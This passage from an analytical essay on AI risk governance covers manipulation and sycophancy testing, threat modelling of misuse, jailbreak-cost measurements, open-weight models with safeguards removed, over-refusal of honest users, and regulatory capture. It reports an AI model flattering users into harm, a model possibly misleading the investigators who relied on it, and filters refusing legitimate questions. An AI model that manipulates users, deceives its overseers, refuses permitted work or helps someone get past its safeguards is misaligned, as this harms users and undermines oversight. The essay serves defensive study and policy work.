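Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework that September. A representative told reporters that the company was tracking the risk and had developed tests with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The April 2026 version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets a "critical capability level" for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, where severe harm could reasonably result. A model that reaches this level needs safeguards and a safety case before outside release. Google asks for only moderate protection against theft of such a model because it expects the harm to come relatively slowly and society to be able to defend itself.

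In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), arguing that it didn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm. OpenAI said it would instead rely on its published rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He accepted that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but not that this excused OpenAI. He pointed out that the earlier framework's highest threshold had described content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. If a model could do that, it is hard to see why the harm would not be severe.

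In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. The framework names harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, though manipulation has not returned to OpenAI's list of tracked categories. It sets three levels each for cyberattacks, for chemical and biological weapons, and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring after release may suit manipulation risks better than testing a model beforehand. When it announced the document, OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its overall approach.

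The two companies are now closer than their public positions suggest. Google also calls its level exploratory, and it publishes no score at which a model would reach it. They still disagree about when to look for manipulation. OpenAI has a good argument about organised propaganda, since testing one model can't reveal a network of false accounts. The argument is weaker for flattery, because developers can test for sycophancy in advance, and monitoring caught the April 2025 update only after it had reached every user.

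Neither framework is designed to catch a repeat of that episode. Google lists manipulation under misuse, so its level concerns people who exploit a model's abilities. OpenAI's definition refers to "strategic distortion" of behaviour, with influence operations and election interference as examples. Nobody plans the harm when a model slowly damages thousands of friendships because users like being agreed with, and the damage never occurs as one severe incident, so ordinary release tests have to cover it.

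### Requirements for the example assistant

The tripwire from the company's pre-mortem counts how often the assistant sides with the user in family quarrels. This measure is flawed because it can include cases where the user is right.

A better test gives the assistant both sides of the same quarrel, in separate conversations. The team writes 500 invented quarrels and counts those in which the assistant tells both people that they are mostly right, which cannot be true of both. Suppose the current version does this in 25 of the 500. Chance alone would usually move the count by about five in either direction (√(500 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 4.9). The team could set the tripwire at 40, which is three times that distance above the current count. If a new version reaches 40, the release stops until the head of model training has found the cause, however much users liked the version in trials. These figures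 are invented, and a real team would need to measure its own starting point. It should also check that the assistant hasn't learned to pass by refusing to take sides, which would be useless to someone with a violent partner.

The team can use the same 500 quarrels to test for slow effects by running each one as a first message, after fifty messages, and with a year of complaints in the assistant's memory. If the count rises from 25 to 60 only when memory is on, the team can look for the cause in how the assistant uses memory. Simulated users will have to write most of these long conversations, and Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative cues in simulated dialogues than in real ones. The simulations are therefore better for comparing two versions of the assistant than for estimating how often it manipulates real people.

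The company should stop counting messages or hours of use as success, and it should not use user ratings both to train the model and to decide whether to ship it. It could survey a random sample of users a month after they took the assistant's advice about a relationship and ask whether they would take it again. The sample has to include people who have stopped using the assistant, since they are the most likely to say no.

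It is safer to apply basic protections to every user than to rely on identifying vulnerable users first. An assistant that works out who is lonely or anxious has also learned whom it could most easily manipulate, and El-Sayed and colleagues warn that fearmongering works better on anxious people. Other users are at risk too. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than humans in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined, and its advantage was only somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue. The assistant should never praise self-starvation, claim to be hurt when a user leaves, or discourage anyone from talking to family or a doctor. If a user says he is in crisis, the assistant can respond without keeping a profile of his weaknesses for later conversations.

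### Is the line clear enough to engineer?

Engineers might object that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is too vague to build to. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that it is "hard to sustain in practice", giving the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames a client about his body. They also list politeness among the features that can help a system persuade, though no sensible company would remove it.

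The objection is right about the boundary, but a test can avoid it. The paired quarrels check whether the assistant's verdict depends on who is asking when the facts are the same. Neither that test nor checking an argument for false claims requires a theory of autonomy. A company can also compare a new version with the old one and ask for an explanation when the count jumps, even if people disagree about individual replies.

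Rules against particular techniques are more troublesome. A ban on appeals to fear would also prohibit a blunt warning about smoking or an unsafe gas heater, and the experiments with Gemini suggest that removing such appeals might not make a model less influential. The team should use signs of these techniques to choose conversations for people to read, not to block replies automatically.

Counting will not settle every case. Suppose a widower talks to the assistant for two hours every evening, says it has kept him going, and sees his friends less than he used to. The assistant has told him nothing false and has never asked him to stay. Reasonable people will disagree about whether these conversations are helping him, so the assistant's designers should decide before launch how it will respond in such cases, such as whether it will ever suggest phoning a friend, and record their reasons.

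## Anticipating deliberate misuse

A person who deliberately misuses an AI assistant has a goal and will try another way if the first one fails. Security engineers prepare for such people by threat modelling, or working out in advance how an attacker could use or break into a system.

### Five questions about an attacker

A threat model for an AI product takes five questions in order: who would attack, what they want, what they lack, what the system adds, and which safeguard stands in the way. The order helps because a system can only give attackers something they lack. For the example assistant, a team might write:

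| Who | Fraud gang | Lone extremist | State-backed hackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they want | Other people's savings | Deaths and publicity | Long, unnoticed access to a government network |
| What they lack | Fluent writers, and time for thousands of conversations | Training, money and anyone to ask | Very little, though more staff would let them attack more targets |
| What the assistant adds | Convincing messages in any language, sent automatically | Patient answers, and perhaps encouragement | Speed |
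| Safeguard in the way | Email cap for new accounts | Refusals, and monitoring across conversations | Identity checks for advanced security work |

A safeguard chosen for one of these attackers may not stop the others. The email cap won't affect the extremist if he never sends email. A refusal that makes him give up might delay the hackers by only ten minutes.

Developers often test a model without saying which attacker they have in mind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes describing every attacker by the same six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. Each attribute has several tiers, which Zhang drew from research on terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity.

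The attacker's profile determines which test is worth running. A developer worried about the lone extremist needs a trial in which novices attempt a harmless stand-in task, some with the model and some without. Having a panel of experts attack the model would only show what experts can do with it. Zhang wants developers to fix the profile before testing, much as medical researchers commit to a method of analysis before they see their results. A company that chose the profile afterwards could pick an attacker the model had failed to help.

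The taxonomy is aimed mainly at developers of open-weight models, who get only one chance to decide. It is still a proposal based on published research, and evaluators would have to use it for a while to learn whether two teams profile the same attacker alike. It also describes attackers' means but not their motives. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington research institute CSIS, terrorist groups tend to be conservative about technology because a failed experiment wastes scarce money and can expose the whole network. Evaluators who profile only means could wrongly assume that a rich, patient group is interested in biology.

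### A pre-mortem of a terrorist attack

In October 2026, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026). They examine which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. They outline two hypothetical scenarios and make nine predictions that events could prove wrong. These predictions are an improvement on the usual list of reasons for failure, because most pre-mortems make no claims that can later be checked.

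Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, explained its main findings in the Harvard Gazette interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. An incident counts as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The researchers chose these figures because some laws on advanced AI use similar ones to define a critical incident. "AI-enabled" is harder to define, because an attacker may have asked a chatbot for something he could have found in a library.

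The researchers expect the source to be either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. A closed model runs on the developer's own computers, so the developer controls all access. Casper reasons that developers of closed models already have good tools and that, if they use all of them, it is not particularly hard to make a model very secure against consistent misuse.

This forecast would be wrong only if attackers used a well-guarded closed model. It also needs a written definition of "poor safeguards" before the attack, because afterwards any model that had helped a terrorist would look poorly guarded.

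Casper sees credible risks within months or a year or two, "if not now", but says it is hard to predict when any particular event will happen. He is more confident about cyberattacks than about biological or chemical attacks, where there is less open research and there has been no major incident so far. Open-weight models have stayed about six months behind the best closed ones, and he thinks one might match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026.

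The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predictions, gave 70%. These figures include accidents as well as attacks and use a damage threshold a hundred times higher than the Belfer forecast's, so they neither confirm nor contradict that forecast.

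Casper recommends that developers of closed models first decide what the model should be able to do, since a model that helps with legitimate virology can probably help with harmful virology too. Developers should filter hazardous research out of the training data and train the model to refuse harmful requests even when users disguise them. They should also monitor inputs, outputs and long sequences of actions, and watch for users who keep returning to dangerous subjects. The training alone can take more than a million hours of computing on specialised chips, which is more than $2 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A large company could easily afford this, but a small one might not be able to.

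### Exotic weapons and ordinary ones

The Belfer paper deals with cyber, biological and chemical attacks, which are also the main concern of AI companies and government institutes. In *Overlooking the obvious*, published in Breaking Defense, Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies objects that terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives. Many of their attacks fail because of incompetence or poor logistics, and a chatbot can help them overcome both. According to CSIS, guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade.

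Government testing in the United States has the same gap. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, notes that the government's agreements to test models before release cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The government appears to have no plans to measure systematically how models respond to requests for help with terrorism in general.

Evidence suggests that conventional attacks deserve more attention. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* describes a covert test in which the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, obtained viable plans for such attacks from four leading chatbots, all of which had refused at first. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, from the same outlet, reports that 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian extremist group, told a researcher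 that the group had used leading AI systems since 2023 to improve its weapons, tactics and security.

Neither source establishes how useful the help was. Nobody tried to carry out the government's plans, and the former fighters were describing their own success. CSIS expects lower-level attackers to become modestly more competent, because violence is difficult and many attacks fail through stress and inexperience that a chatbot can't fix. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, also from the Combating Terrorism Center, finds limited evidence that these tools significantly improve what terrorists can do.

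A modest improvement in attackers' abilities can matter if it applies to many attacks. Suppose conventional terrorism kills 3,000 people a year and AI help makes it 5% deadlier, adding 150 deaths. Suppose AI also raises the yearly chance of a biological attack that would kill 10,000 people by one percentage point, adding 100 expected deaths. These figures are invented, and the biological attack could be far worse, but they show why Brobst asks companies to weigh a threat's probability as well as its size. He wants them to treat conventional threats as about equally important, hire people who know about them, strengthen the relevant safeguards, and work with police and intelligence agencies to identify suspicious accounts.

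### From safeguard tests to a risk estimate

Once a company has decided which attackers to plan for and which safeguards to use, it still needs to decide whether the product is safe enough to release. A misuse safety case is meant to answer this by connecting test results to what attackers do in the real world. Clymer et al. (2025) show how a hypothetical developer could do this. Testers try to get past the safeguards, and the developer records how much effort they need. The developer then uses that measurement in a model to estimate how many attackers would give up and how much harm the rest could do.

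In simplified form, the calculation is:

extra incidents a year = would-be attackers × share able to follow through × rise in their chance of success × share that the safeguards fail to stop

Suppose 1,000 people a year want to use the example assistant for a mass-casualty attack, and 2% of them, or 20, can follow through. Without safeguards, the assistant raises each of those 20 people's chance of success by 1.5 percentage points, which adds 0.3 incidents a year (20 × 0.015), or about one every three years. If safeguards stop 90% of these attackers, the figure drops to 0.03, or about one every 33 years.

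The 90% combines the testers' results with a judgement about attackers' patience. The company might use estimates like these:

| Effort needed to get past the safeguards | Attackers who would persist | Extra incidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 0.27 |
| 10 hours | 50% | 0.15 |
| 40 hours | 10% | 0.03 |

If testers need 40 hours at launch, the estimated risk is 0.03. If somebody then posts a working method online, the effort could fall to an hour and the risk would rise ninefold. The developer therefore has to keep testing after release. It could set a threshold of ten hours, below which the head of security must restrict the product until a fix is ready.

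Safeguard tests provide only one part of this calculation. A trial with novices might provide the 1.5 points, but no test of the model can establish how many people want to attack or how many could follow through. If 10% rather than 2% could follow through, the estimate would be 0.15 even if every safeguard worked as measured. The testers' results may also be a poor guide to what attackers can do, because attackers can share discoveries and have no deadline.

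Some researchers doubt that testing can support a claim of safety. Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In the same month, February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive evaluation it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A safety case doesn't remove this doubt, but it states the 2% and the 1.5 points explicitly so that critics can dispute them.

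### How far developers differ

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much it costs to get past the safeguards of four leading models. The researchers tested the models against jailbreaks, which are ways of presenting a request that get a model to give help it would otherwise refuse. They combined 67 techniques, most adapted from public sources, into 1,000 random jailbreaks and 500 guided by experts. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and cyber.

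These were the results in the week of 13 July 2026:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 expert-guided ones | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

For the two models that were not broken, the researchers calculated a minimum cost from the number of failed attempts. The cost of breaking a leading model varied more than a hundredfold.

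Expert-guided attempts found many more jailbreaks than random ones, but mostly in the same places. Across the ten combinations of the two weaker models and the five fields, the success rates of the two methods were closely correlated (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match). Either developer could therefore have found where its model was weak with a cheap automated search. Improvement between versions was uneven. Grok 4.5 no longer had the ten universal jailbreaks in biology that experts had found in Grok 4.3, but it had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more, in the other four fields.

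A zero in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. If none of 1,000 random attempts is a universal jailbreak, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of attempts. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so if the sample was representative, as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks could remain. Timm and colleagues also left out methods that adapt to a model's replies. This may partly explain why government investigators got plans from earlier versions of Claude and ChatGPT, although the investigators had a different task and needed only one success.

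FAR.AI has turned the test into a minimal standard. To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards that stop any known or easily discovered example of these jailbreaks from reliably producing usable help in the five fields. Timm and colleagues recommend separate screens for the request, the model's reasoning and its answer, which help most if they share no weakness. They add that a model can meet the standard and still be insecure. A model that fails it lacks protections that other developers have described publicly and already use. The standard could also supply the definition that the Belfer forecast needs, at least for these five fields.

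### When attackers go elsewhere

The safety case for the example assistant assumes that blocked attackers give up. The safeguards stop 18 of the 20 attackers able to follow through. Suppose 12 of those 18 move to a rival's equally capable model with almost no safeguards. They add 0.18 incidents a year (12 × 0.015), which brings the total to 0.21. The first company's estimate of 0.03 is still correct for its own product, but its safeguards cut total incidents by only 30%, rather than 90%.

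Developers often judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what attackers could already do. If two companies each offer an unguarded model, this measure can excuse both, since each can correctly say that its model adds no risk because attackers could use the other, yet the 0.3 incidents a year still happen. Zhang notes that marginal risk needs a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish. A baseline that assumes every rival meets FAR.AI's standard would at least stop two careless developers from using each other's models as an excuse.

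Improving the weakest popular model may therefore do more good than perfecting the strongest. A public leaderboard pressures the lowest-ranked developers to improve, but it also shows attackers which models are easiest to exploit. FAR.AI published shortened examples and gave the full transcripts only to the affected companies. This seems a sensible compromise, since anyone with $58 and some skill could have found the weakness anyway.

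### Why open weights limit safeguards

Most of the safeguards Casper recommends run on the developer's computers. The developer can screen requests, monitor accounts, ban users and repair a filter when somebody finds a way around it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it without these protections. Only the safeguards trained into the model remain, and users can remove those by retraining it. Casper estimates that removing safeguards or improving harmful abilities costs hundreds of dollars, or a few thousand at most.

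Few attackers would have to alter a model themselves, because other people publish altered copies. Casper counts about 15,000 uncensored models on Hugging Face, while CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* cites more than 29,000 repositories that advertise such models. The two counts may come from different searches, and neither measures how many of the models are any good.

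The same report describes a test by Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that put hundreds of requests to more than 130 models. A model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100 for refusing. Three in five failed. Open-weight models generally scored about as well as closed ones, but every model with its safeguards removed failed. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 as released and about 3 in a version without safeguards.

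The drop from 97 to 3 measures the model's willingness to answer, not its skill. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and the test did not check whether a person could have acted on its answers. The danger grows as open models become more capable. Zhang reports that in August 2025 OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's best closed models on a test of practical laboratory knowledge related to biological risk.

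In the worked example, safeguards stop 90% of attackers. Publishing the assistant's weights would reduce that share towards zero, and the estimate would return to 0.3 incidents a year. It would stay there because nobody can recall the copies.

Data filtering is harder for an attacker to undo. If the developer leaves hazardous research out of the training data and this cuts the rise in attackers' success from 1.5 points to 0.5, the result is 0.1 incidents a year, no matter who runs the model. An attacker could try to put the missing knowledge back, but would need the data and the skill to use it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes filtering among its priorities for open-weight models. It also calls for tools to trace harmful models in circulation, and for pre-release tests in which the developer retrains its own model to do harm. Such tests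 are much closer to what an attacker would do than giving the released version ordinary requests.

Openness also has benefits. Outside researchers can study the models, no single company controls them, and defenders can use them to find weaknesses in their own systems. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for policies that go beyond a choice between open and closed. One intermediate step is to host a model for some months before publishing its weights. According to The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Warns AI Is Becoming a Counterterrorism Threat*, Tech Against Terrorism opposes a ban on open models and prefers stronger checks during evaluation and distribution. A site that hosts models could refuse copies stripped of their safeguards, which would stop casual users, but determined ones would look elsewhere.

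Open models also affect the case for safeguards on closed ones. The safeguards on the example assistant prevent 0.27 incidents a year if no blocked attacker switches to another model. If an equally capable open model appears after six months and every blocked attacker moves to it, they prevent about 0.135 incidents in the first year and none after that. The safeguards then delay misuse by six months, which is valuable if banks, hospitals and software companies use the time to repair their systems.

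### The cost to honest users

Safeguards also block people who mean no harm. Suppose 20,000 of the assistant's ten million weekly users ask about dangerous germs or poisons, and nearly all of them are students, nurses, novelists or scientists. A filter that wrongly refuses 1% of them turns away 200 people a week, or about 10,400 a year. If the safeguards prevent an average of 0.27 incidents a year, with 50 deaths each, they save an average of 13.5 lives a year. That is about 770 mistaken refusals for each life saved, or about 2,300 if 12 of the 18 blocked attackers go elsewhere.

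Even the higher figure looks acceptable if a refusal means ten minutes of annoyance, but less so if one of the refusals delays work on a vaccine. Counting jailbreaks doesn't measure this harm, since a model that refused every chemistry question would have no jailbreaks. The company should therefore also measure how often the assistant refuses a fixed set of honest questions, and delay a new version if that number rises sharply.

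Asking users why they want to know doesn't help much, because a liar can give the same reason as a real scientist. In an earlier Tech Against Terrorism study of 27 models, compliance with the same technical requests rose from 17% to 42% when testers changed only the stated purpose. The company could instead verify scientists through their employers and give them a less restricted version, while everyone else uses one with less hazardous knowledge. That would work for a university virologist, but it would work badly for a student in a country where few institutions can vouch for her.

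Conventional attacks make the trade-off harder because they rely on ordinary knowledge. A filter for advanced virology affects a small profession, but one for machinery, chemicals and travel would affect farmers, mechanics and tourists. This is a fair defence of companies that concentrate on exotic weapons, but it doesn't excuse every failure. Some of Tech Against Terrorism's requests began with the user saying he was a terrorist, and refusing those would barely affect honest users.

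Watching accounts over time avoids many mistaken refusals, because a single odd question need not count against anyone, but users lose some privacy. Brobst wants companies to help the authorities find suspicious accounts even if the conversations don't immediately break the terms of use, and CSIS warns that counterterrorism tools of this kind often put civil liberties at substantial risk. Casper recommends "shadow banning", in which a company restricts an account without telling its owner. This keeps an attacker from learning what gave him away, but an honest user can't appeal a restriction she doesn't know about. The company could put a time limit on such restrictions, after which staff must either tell the user or lift the restriction.

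## Anticipating capture of the overseers

Filters, tripwires and safety cases all rely on people to report bad results and act on them. These people have employers, careers and friends in the industry, and a company that dislikes their findings may find it easier to change the overseers than the product. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in the regulation of transport, medicines and banks.

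### What counts as capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire their own regulation and get most of the benefit from it. Governments can give firms things they can't easily arrange for themselves, such as subsidies, fixed prices and barriers to new competitors. Suppose a rule transfers $100 million a year from ten million users to four companies. Each company gains $25 million, which would pay for a lot of lobbying, while each user loses $10 and has little reason to read about the rule.

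Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". The article also overstated how regularly capture happens. A critique published by ProMarket objects to Stigler's claim that it happens "as a rule", and industries have lost fights over rules they opposed. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes economist Sam Peltzman's less absolute version of the theory, in which a rule can help the public and still favour large firms. For example, drug trials protect patients, but an established company can afford them more easily than a small one.

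*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by David Moss and Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *Dark Speculation*, sets a stricter standard of proof. Someone who alleges capture should first state what the public interest requires, in a form that others can dispute. They should then show that policy shifted away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about. Without that evidence, a rule that suits an industry might be a mistake or good policy rather than capture.

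Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, the public is still better off with the regulation than with none. Under strong capture, it would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it completely. Suppose a state requires outside audits of email tools like the example assistant's. The audits cost $20 million a year and prevent $100 million of fraud. Lobbying then makes them so superficial that they prevent only $50 million. This is weak capture, because the rule still does $30 million more good than harm, and the remedy is to repair it. The capture would be strong if the audits prevented only $10 million of fraud and also drove out competitors, costing users another $15 million in higher prices, because the rule would then do $25 million more harm than good.

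By this standard, a review team that becomes lenient through tiredness and deadlines isn't captured unless somebody wanted it to happen. Proof of intent matters more when accusing someone than when designing a system. A designer needs a broader definition, because a reviewer who no longer finds faults is dangerous whatever the cause.

### Influence on AI policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts about what capture could look like in American AI policy and how companies might cause it.

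| Channel | How it works | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby officials directly | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies influence research through money and jobs | 10 |
| Information management | Companies control what officials learn about the technology | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials defer to people they admire | 7 |
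| Media capture | Companies shape press coverage | 7 |

The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others. The counts measure how often each channel came up in a small group of interviews, so they can't show which channel changes policy most.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, searched news articles about large international AI events for signs of influence and found 27 established patterns of corporate capture. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* compares the companies' methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News articles are better evidence that companies tried to gain influence than that they succeeded. They also omit what journalists didn't hear about, probably including the most effective private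 conversations.

Election spending is easier to see. In August 2025, backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. It opposes much state regulation of AI, and its first declared target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. Companies therefore funded both sides of the argument, though not equally. The spending shows that they tried to influence policy, but proving capture would also require showing that the money helped to change it.

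A stalled plan for federal oversight comes closer to capture. In September 2026, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* cited unnamed sources who described a White House plan for a regulator run jointly with industry. Officials had drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted a body with federal oversight, so one part of the industry prevailed over another.

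Staff also move between companies and the bodies that check them. The three developers now plan a standards body of their own, and 李 reports that the people under consideration to lead or advise it include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump; Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, which evaluates the developers' models; and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the federal government's AI testing centre. The developers had not approached everyone on the list, and being considered for a job doesn't prove anything about a person's judgement. But there are so few experts that one person can be connected to the company, the public tester and the new standards body. Overseers who share staff and friends may also share blind spots, a common-cause failure that doesn't appear on an organisation chart.

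### Information, money and careers

Developers often reply that only they understand their systems well enough to oversee them, and this is partly true. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that industry insiders doubt the federal testing centre has the expertise or money to examine the most advanced models. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach also depended heavily on the company it was investigating. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' messages, although a version of that model had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

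A public body that needs a company's knowledge can require access and hire people to interpret what they find, so its need doesn't justify letting the company decide. Fifty inquiries as large as METR's would cost about $20 million a year in computing, which a government can afford. The European Union has appointed a panel of 60 independent experts who can formally alert the European Commission to a dangerous model. A third of the panel can ask the Commission to demand documents from the model's developer. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and OpenAI said it would do the same. This access is valuable, but a company that grants it voluntarily can withdraw it.

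More documents won't necessarily help an outside evaluator. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wendy Wagner, 2010) describes how companies can overwhelm a regulator with technical material until only the industry can follow the discussion. An evaluator therefore needs the right to choose and run tests, as well as permission to read documents.

Funding creates another kind of dependence. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and has advised Anthropic's competitor xAI, helped publicise a statement criticising Anthropic in November 2026. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes his claim that numerous safety groups privately agreed with the statement but feared losing relationships or future funding if they signed. He doesn't name the groups, so outsiders can't check the claim, but the incentive he describes is real.

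One remedy is to have every developer pay fees into a shared fund that somebody else distributes. American drug companies have paid such fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992, and in exchange the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. A shared fund stops a single company from punishing a single reviewer, but the industry can still bargain collectively over the terms on which it pays. An AI fund should therefore have a budget fixed for several years and no deadlines that the developers helped to set.

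The hope of a better job can influence an official before any company makes an offer. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan and colleagues, 2015) found signs that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, enforced the rules more aggressively if they later left for private law firms. They may have wanted to show their skill.

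A cooling-off period, during which former officials can't work for companies they oversaw, would target the behaviour found among the patent examiners, though neither study tested one. It could keep good people out of public service in AI, where a year away from the work is a long time and companies pay far more than governments. Paying former officials during that year would make this less likely.

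### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence for a remedy comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Heavily polluting plants there had to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The state already licensed auditors and limited how long each could audit the same plant.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. The researchers left 240 under the old system and randomly selected 233 for a new one with four changes:

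- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The improvement also held for auditors who worked under both systems at once, so the same people behaved differently under different incentives.

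The plants then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. This result is especially useful because more honest reporting protects people only if someone acts on it. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so its results don't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. A hypothetical example suggests why the changes work better in combination. Suppose an auditor expects $300,000 in future profit from a client, and a critical report reduces her chance of keeping the client from 90% to 40%. The critical report then costs her $150,000 in expected profit. If engineers recheck one report in five, the penalty for a false report has to exceed $750,000 ($150,000 ÷ 0.2) to make lying unprofitable. With random assignment, a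 critical report doesn't affect her next job, so a much smaller penalty is enough.

AI audits differ in ways that could weaken the effect. A second engineer can check a pollution reading by measuring the same chimney again, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a model manipulates people. There are few qualified AI auditors, and many of them hope for other work from the developers they would audit. Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish plants. Assigning AI auditors at random would reproduce very little of the experiment if the only choices were three firms friendly to the developers and nobody was responsible for receiving a bad report.

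### Capture inside companies

A company's safety staff are even closer to the people they check. OpenAI's non-profit board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees, many of whom stood to gain from a planned share sale, threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board. A law firm later found that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal, so the episode was not simply a defeat for safety. But it still showed that a board with legal authority can be unable to enforce its decision when investors, staff and a rival employer all oppose it.

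Safety teams can lose influence without any such confrontation. OpenAI created a team in 2023 to work on controlling future AI systems and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team dissolved in May 2024 after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had just resigned, but he had been well placed to see how the company divided its resources.

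Anthropic has a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can appoint a majority of its directors. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to Hashim and colleagues, so more shareholders now have a financial interest in what the trust does.

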